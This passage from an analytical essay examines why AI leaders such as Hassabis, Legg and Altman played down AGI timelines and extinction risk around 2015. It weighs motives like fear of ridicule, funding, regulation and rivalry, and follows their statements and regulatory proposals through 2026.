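Reports from the time don't confirm a 20-year plan. IBTimes UK covered a 2015 talk in which Hassabis called DeepMind "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI". He repeated the comparison at the British Museum that November, where, according to Bell, he described "ambitious, long-term goals", again without a date. He was probably thinking of the concentration of talent, since he went on to say how many PhDs DeepMind had. The comparison fits poorly with a goal many decades away, because President Kennedy gave the real Apollo programme less than nine years to reach the Moon. The nearest thing to confirmation is Legg's forecast of 2028, which Hassabis must have known about.

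Hassabis described more doubt at Stanford in May 2026, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026). In DeepMind's early days, its program kept losing the video game Pong 21–nil while the money ran out, and he wondered whether the company was ten or even twenty years too early. He also said he had thought about AGI's effects on society from the beginning because "we were planning for success", even though success had "seemed very improbable". Hassabis may have aimed for 2030 without expecting to meet that date. If so, "many decades" may have been his real estimate, and he may now be remembering the target instead.

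He said one scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, could learn language from the internet without acting in the world. Google researchers introduced transformers in 2017, after he had made most of his "decades" remarks, so he had an honest reason to shorten his forecast later.

A belief that AGI was distant can't explain why Legg kept quiet. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made his forecast more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that he hadn't changed his mind since. So he still held it in January 2015, when he signed the Edge essay that allowed a generation for the remaining work. That would run to about 2040, which was late by his forecast but not impossible.

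### Ridicule from other researchers

A leader who feared ridicule would have spoken freely to people who shared his concerns and vaguely to everyone else, then more openly once respected scientists shared them too. Legg's behaviour fits this pattern closely. He gave his frankest answers in 2011 to LessWrong, whose readers already took the subject seriously. He told TIME that he often raised AGI's timing and risks with job applicants to test their reactions, because many people thought such talk was "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him led her to worry about her children's future.

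Legg also said that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, had thought him "pretty crazy" for his forecast, though both changed their minds in 2023. If two of the field's most honoured researchers thought this of DeepMind's chief scientist, he had good reason to expect worse from others. But he used people's reactions to choose colleagues, so he wasn't hiding his views from those he wanted to hire.

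Rishi Sunak felt the same embarrassment as prime minister in 2023, when he put "loss of control" on the agenda of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026) quotes him as admitting that he "worried it sounded like science fiction". Sunak now advises the AI company Anthropic, so he has an interest in saying that events have proved him right, but here he was describing his own worry. Eight years before the summit, the DeepMind founders had blamed Hollywood for the doomsday images in the press.

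Fear of ridicule explains less of Hassabis's caution, because he had already announced the most mockable part of his plan in public. Hal Hodson's profile of DeepMind for the magazine *1843*, from about 2019, describes the 2010 conference in San Francisco where Hassabis first named the company. Other talks had titles such as "AI against Aging". Hassabis called his "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", which kept the ambition but made it sound like laboratory work. He may have said AGI was "decades" away for the same reason, since a distant AGI sounds more scientific than an imminent one. Being thought eccentric even helped him with one investor. According to *Book review*, Peter Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was clearly contrarian, and lost interest by 2012 partly because it had become too mainstream.

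For OpenAI, ridicule was a problem mostly because it would have hurt recruitment. Brockman wanted the launch post to appeal to researchers, who would not have joined founders they found absurd.

### Google, donors and recruits

A leader who spoke cautiously to protect his funding would say less about AI risk after receiving the money, write more mildly for the company than for himself, and speak more freely after leaving.

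Legg became quieter after the sale to Google, when he told LessWrong that DeepMind was not doing any media. The closest thing to a reason for such caution comes from Hodson, who writes that DeepMind thought it had to proceed carefully "to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI", and that some researchers complained about the layers of internal approval they needed before submitting a paper. This is Hodson's summary, based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, and it describes the company around 2019, after the period covered here. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about its agreement with Google, and Hassabis turned down several interview requests.

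The founders had a lot to lose if the public became alarmed. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and billed other parts of Alphabet only £54 million. Hodson says its successes brought favourable publicity, which it used as leverage with its owner. Accounts differ on how badly it had needed a buyer. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash before the sale, while *Book review* describes uncomfortable funding constraints. But by 2017, DeepMind could not have continued for long without Google or an equally rich backer.

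Google was probably not the reason Suleyman dismissed the existential threat from AI in 2015, when he worked there. He described it in much the same way in 2023, after he had left, calling it a "completely bonkers distraction".

Altman's blog posts in early 2015 were blunter than OpenAI's announcement that December. He had no parent company, but by December he needed researchers and donors. AGI had not become more distant in those ten months, and he had already shown that he didn't mind being laughed at or asking for regulation. The need to recruit is therefore the best explanation for the milder announcement, although Brockman and Sutskever signed it and Altman kept writing bluntly under his own name.

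Hassabis still works for Alphabet and now speaks far more dramatically, which complicates this explanation. In May 2026 he closed a Google event by saying that people would look back on this time as "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of an era transformed by AGI. At Stanford that week, university president Jonathan Levin remarked that Google's press team might not have been thrilled.

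Commercial pressure can explain both the early caution and the later frankness if the incentives changed. In 2015, predicting imminent AGI could alarm the public and bring in little money. By 2026 it could attract enormous investment, and Hassabis suspected that some of the confident talk from other leaders had "ulterior motives" such as raising money. A founder who cared only about money might have called AGI distant then and near now, whatever he believed, so his later frankness doesn't prove that he is finally saying what he thinks.

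### Bad rules and faster rivals

Legg gave this reason in 2011, when he told Kruel that wider worry about AI might lead companies and governments to panic secretly and start an arms race. Hassabis has described a similar fear, but only in retrospect. He said at Stanford that 10 or 15 years earlier he had been "very worried" about a race starting as more companies and ambitious technology leaders realised how important AI would be. He would have preferred to build AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with the best minds checking one another's work. He said AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but researchers could have used parts of the technology to cure diseases in the meantime.

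A project modeled on CERN would be more open than the secluded single project in Mallaby's biography, because CERN belongs to its member states and publishes its results. Hassabis may have wanted each at different times, or his idea may have become more open as he retold it.

Hassabis did not act as if he wanted to keep AI's importance secret. He told Musk about superintelligence in 2012, and Musk later helped found a rival. DeepMind also staged AlphaGo's match in Seoul, which Hodson says 280 million people watched. Someone who didn't want powerful people to notice AI would have had good reason to cancel such a public event. If Hassabis was hiding anything from potential rivals, it was only the danger, which was the part least likely to attract them.

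Hassabis has consistently opposed regulating AI too early. In 2015 he told the BBC it was much too early for regulation. In 2024 he argued that anyone who had regulated AI five years before would have regulated something completely different from what arrived. At Stanford he said that rules written two years earlier would be "ancient history", and that he wanted "smart regulation" that could adapt quickly. He may well have played down the danger partly to avoid bad rules, but he was always open about opposing early ones.

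Altman was asking every government to regulate superhuman machines in early 2015, so fear of regulation can't explain why he spoke cautiously that December, although the rules would have applied to him once he had a laboratory.

### Altman's answer to the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Blumenthal called jobs his own biggest nightmare, then asked what Altman's was and whether Altman shared that concern.

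Altman answered the senator by talking about jobs and did not say that the sentence had been about extinction. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he said that GPT-4 would automate some jobs entirely and create better ones. He described it as "a tool, not a creature", over which people have a great deal of control. CNN (2023) also quoted him as saying he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be".

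Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told the committee that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman said his worst fears were that the field and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He said this was why he and his colleagues had started the company. He added that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", but he still didn't mention anyone dying.

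The senator had introduced the mistake, and correcting a friendly chairman in public is awkward. Altman may also have been answering the last thing he heard. But when another witness pointed out the omission, Altman used a phrase that could cover anything from disinformation to human extinction. He had spent much longer reassuring the committee about a product his company was selling. The usual excuses for caution were weak by then, because Hinton and Bengio had made the fear of AI respectable, Altman was in favour of regulation, and the AI race had already begun. The remaining explanations are the company's interests or a habit of giving each audience the version it would find easiest to hear.

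### The extinction statement of 2023

Two weeks later the subject was easier to discuss openly. Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement with Hinton, Bengio and the heads of other major laboratories, including OpenAI. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 people signed. Meta was the only leading developer missing from the list.

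The open letter that DeepMind's founders had signed in January 2015 avoided the word "extinction". The new sentence still committed the signatories to very little, because it didn't say what anyone should do. Hassabis told Mallaby that he had "thought long and hard" about signing and would have liked another sentence on the benefits. He signed because he thought credible people should oppose the idea that there was no risk. In future, anyone who cited Yann LeCun to argue against debating safety would have to deal with a list of signatories that included Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis himself.

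This is the best evidence that Hassabis worried about credibility. He wanted eminent names beside his own, and he got them only after Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds. But credibility can't be the only reason for his caution, because he had already told TIME in November 2022 that he was against moving fast and breaking things. He also told Mallaby that "We have no idea of the timescale", although in 2015 he had claimed to know it to within a few decades.

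That March, Bengio and others had called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, and Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all declined to sign. Hassabis argued that only the signatories would stop, while chips and data centres would continue to improve. After a long moratorium, he said, the world would be "beholden to random actors" instead of a few laboratories whose leaders knew one another. So his fear of helping rivals kept him from supporting a pause at the time, but it didn't keep him from talking about extinction.

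### What Hassabis and Altman said in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, Hassabis told Axios that rules had to be international because nations would otherwise compete, and that he was surprised how little people discussed life after AGI "given the relatively short timelines". In April 2026 he spoke in London about a "gnawing feeling" that "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity" mattered more than the commercial race. Ahmed (2026), who reported this in *Forget the chatbot wars*, had also conducted the 2015 BBC interview in which Hassabis said anything worth worrying about was decades away.

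That July, Hassabis published a plan for regulation. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he wanted an American standards body to see new models 30 days before launch, and leading laboratories to coordinate a "slowdown" if it found serious risks. This answers his objection to the 2023 letter, since the main competitors would slow down together. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his plan to FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling a model. Altman proposed a forum led by the United States, closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and could deny them access to models and markets. He was returning to a position he took in 2015, when he asked for government monitoring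 of AI projects anywhere in the world.

Axios also reported the criticism that complicated rules would favour large companies, which already have the lawyers and safety staff that a new competitor might lack. The Trump administration had stepped in twice that summer to restrict or delay new models, so the laboratories also had reason to propose rules before officials improvised more.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of AI's capabilities. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that "the details need working through", and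 he linked it to his own proposal. He promised nothing specific in his reply, which Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* gives in full. Altman's promise is better evidence of sincerity than Hassabis's reply because the public can check whether Altman kept it.

Each of the four motives could have produced this change, because AGI now looks close, famous scientists share the fear, talk of powerful AI attracts investors, and everyone has already joined the race that a warning might once have started. Hassabis first became more direct in late 2022, before Hinton and Bengio spoke out, which is weak evidence that advances in the technology were changing his mind. He gave that reason at Stanford, where he said society needed to hear about the singularity "because we don't have long to prepare".

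### The leaders one by one

The simplest explanation, that the leaders' public statements reflected their private forecasts, fits Sutskever best. He told Musk privately in early 2016 that researchers lacked key ideas, and by July 2017 he thought AGI might arrive within a decade. Three months later he put his name to a newspaper article on AI's existential threat. He became more open as he came to expect AGI sooner.

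Brockman explained his caution by writing that OpenAI's message should appeal to researchers. Altman probably used milder language in December 2015 for the same reason, but this is an inference from timing, and his Senate answer suggests he could be just as evasive when he wasn't hiring.

Legg expected AGI soon and feared it, so his silence needs another explanation. He had two good reasons to stay quiet, the mockery he described to TIME and an employer that kept him away from the press. His worry about an arms race may also have contributed, and he is the only one of the six on record before 2014 as giving it as a reason for caution.

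Suleyman probably meant it when he called existential risk a distraction. He said so both while at Google and after leaving, and by 2023 no one would have laughed at him for taking the risk seriously.

Hassabis is the hardest to judge. He probably doubted that AGI would come by 2030, and he had watched his company fail at Pong. But he had a 20-year plan and his chief scientist expected AGI by 2028, so he could have told the BBC what he later told Mallaby, that nobody knew the timescale. Instead he said "decades", which was more comfortable for Google and a nervous public, and made the same ambition sound like sober science.
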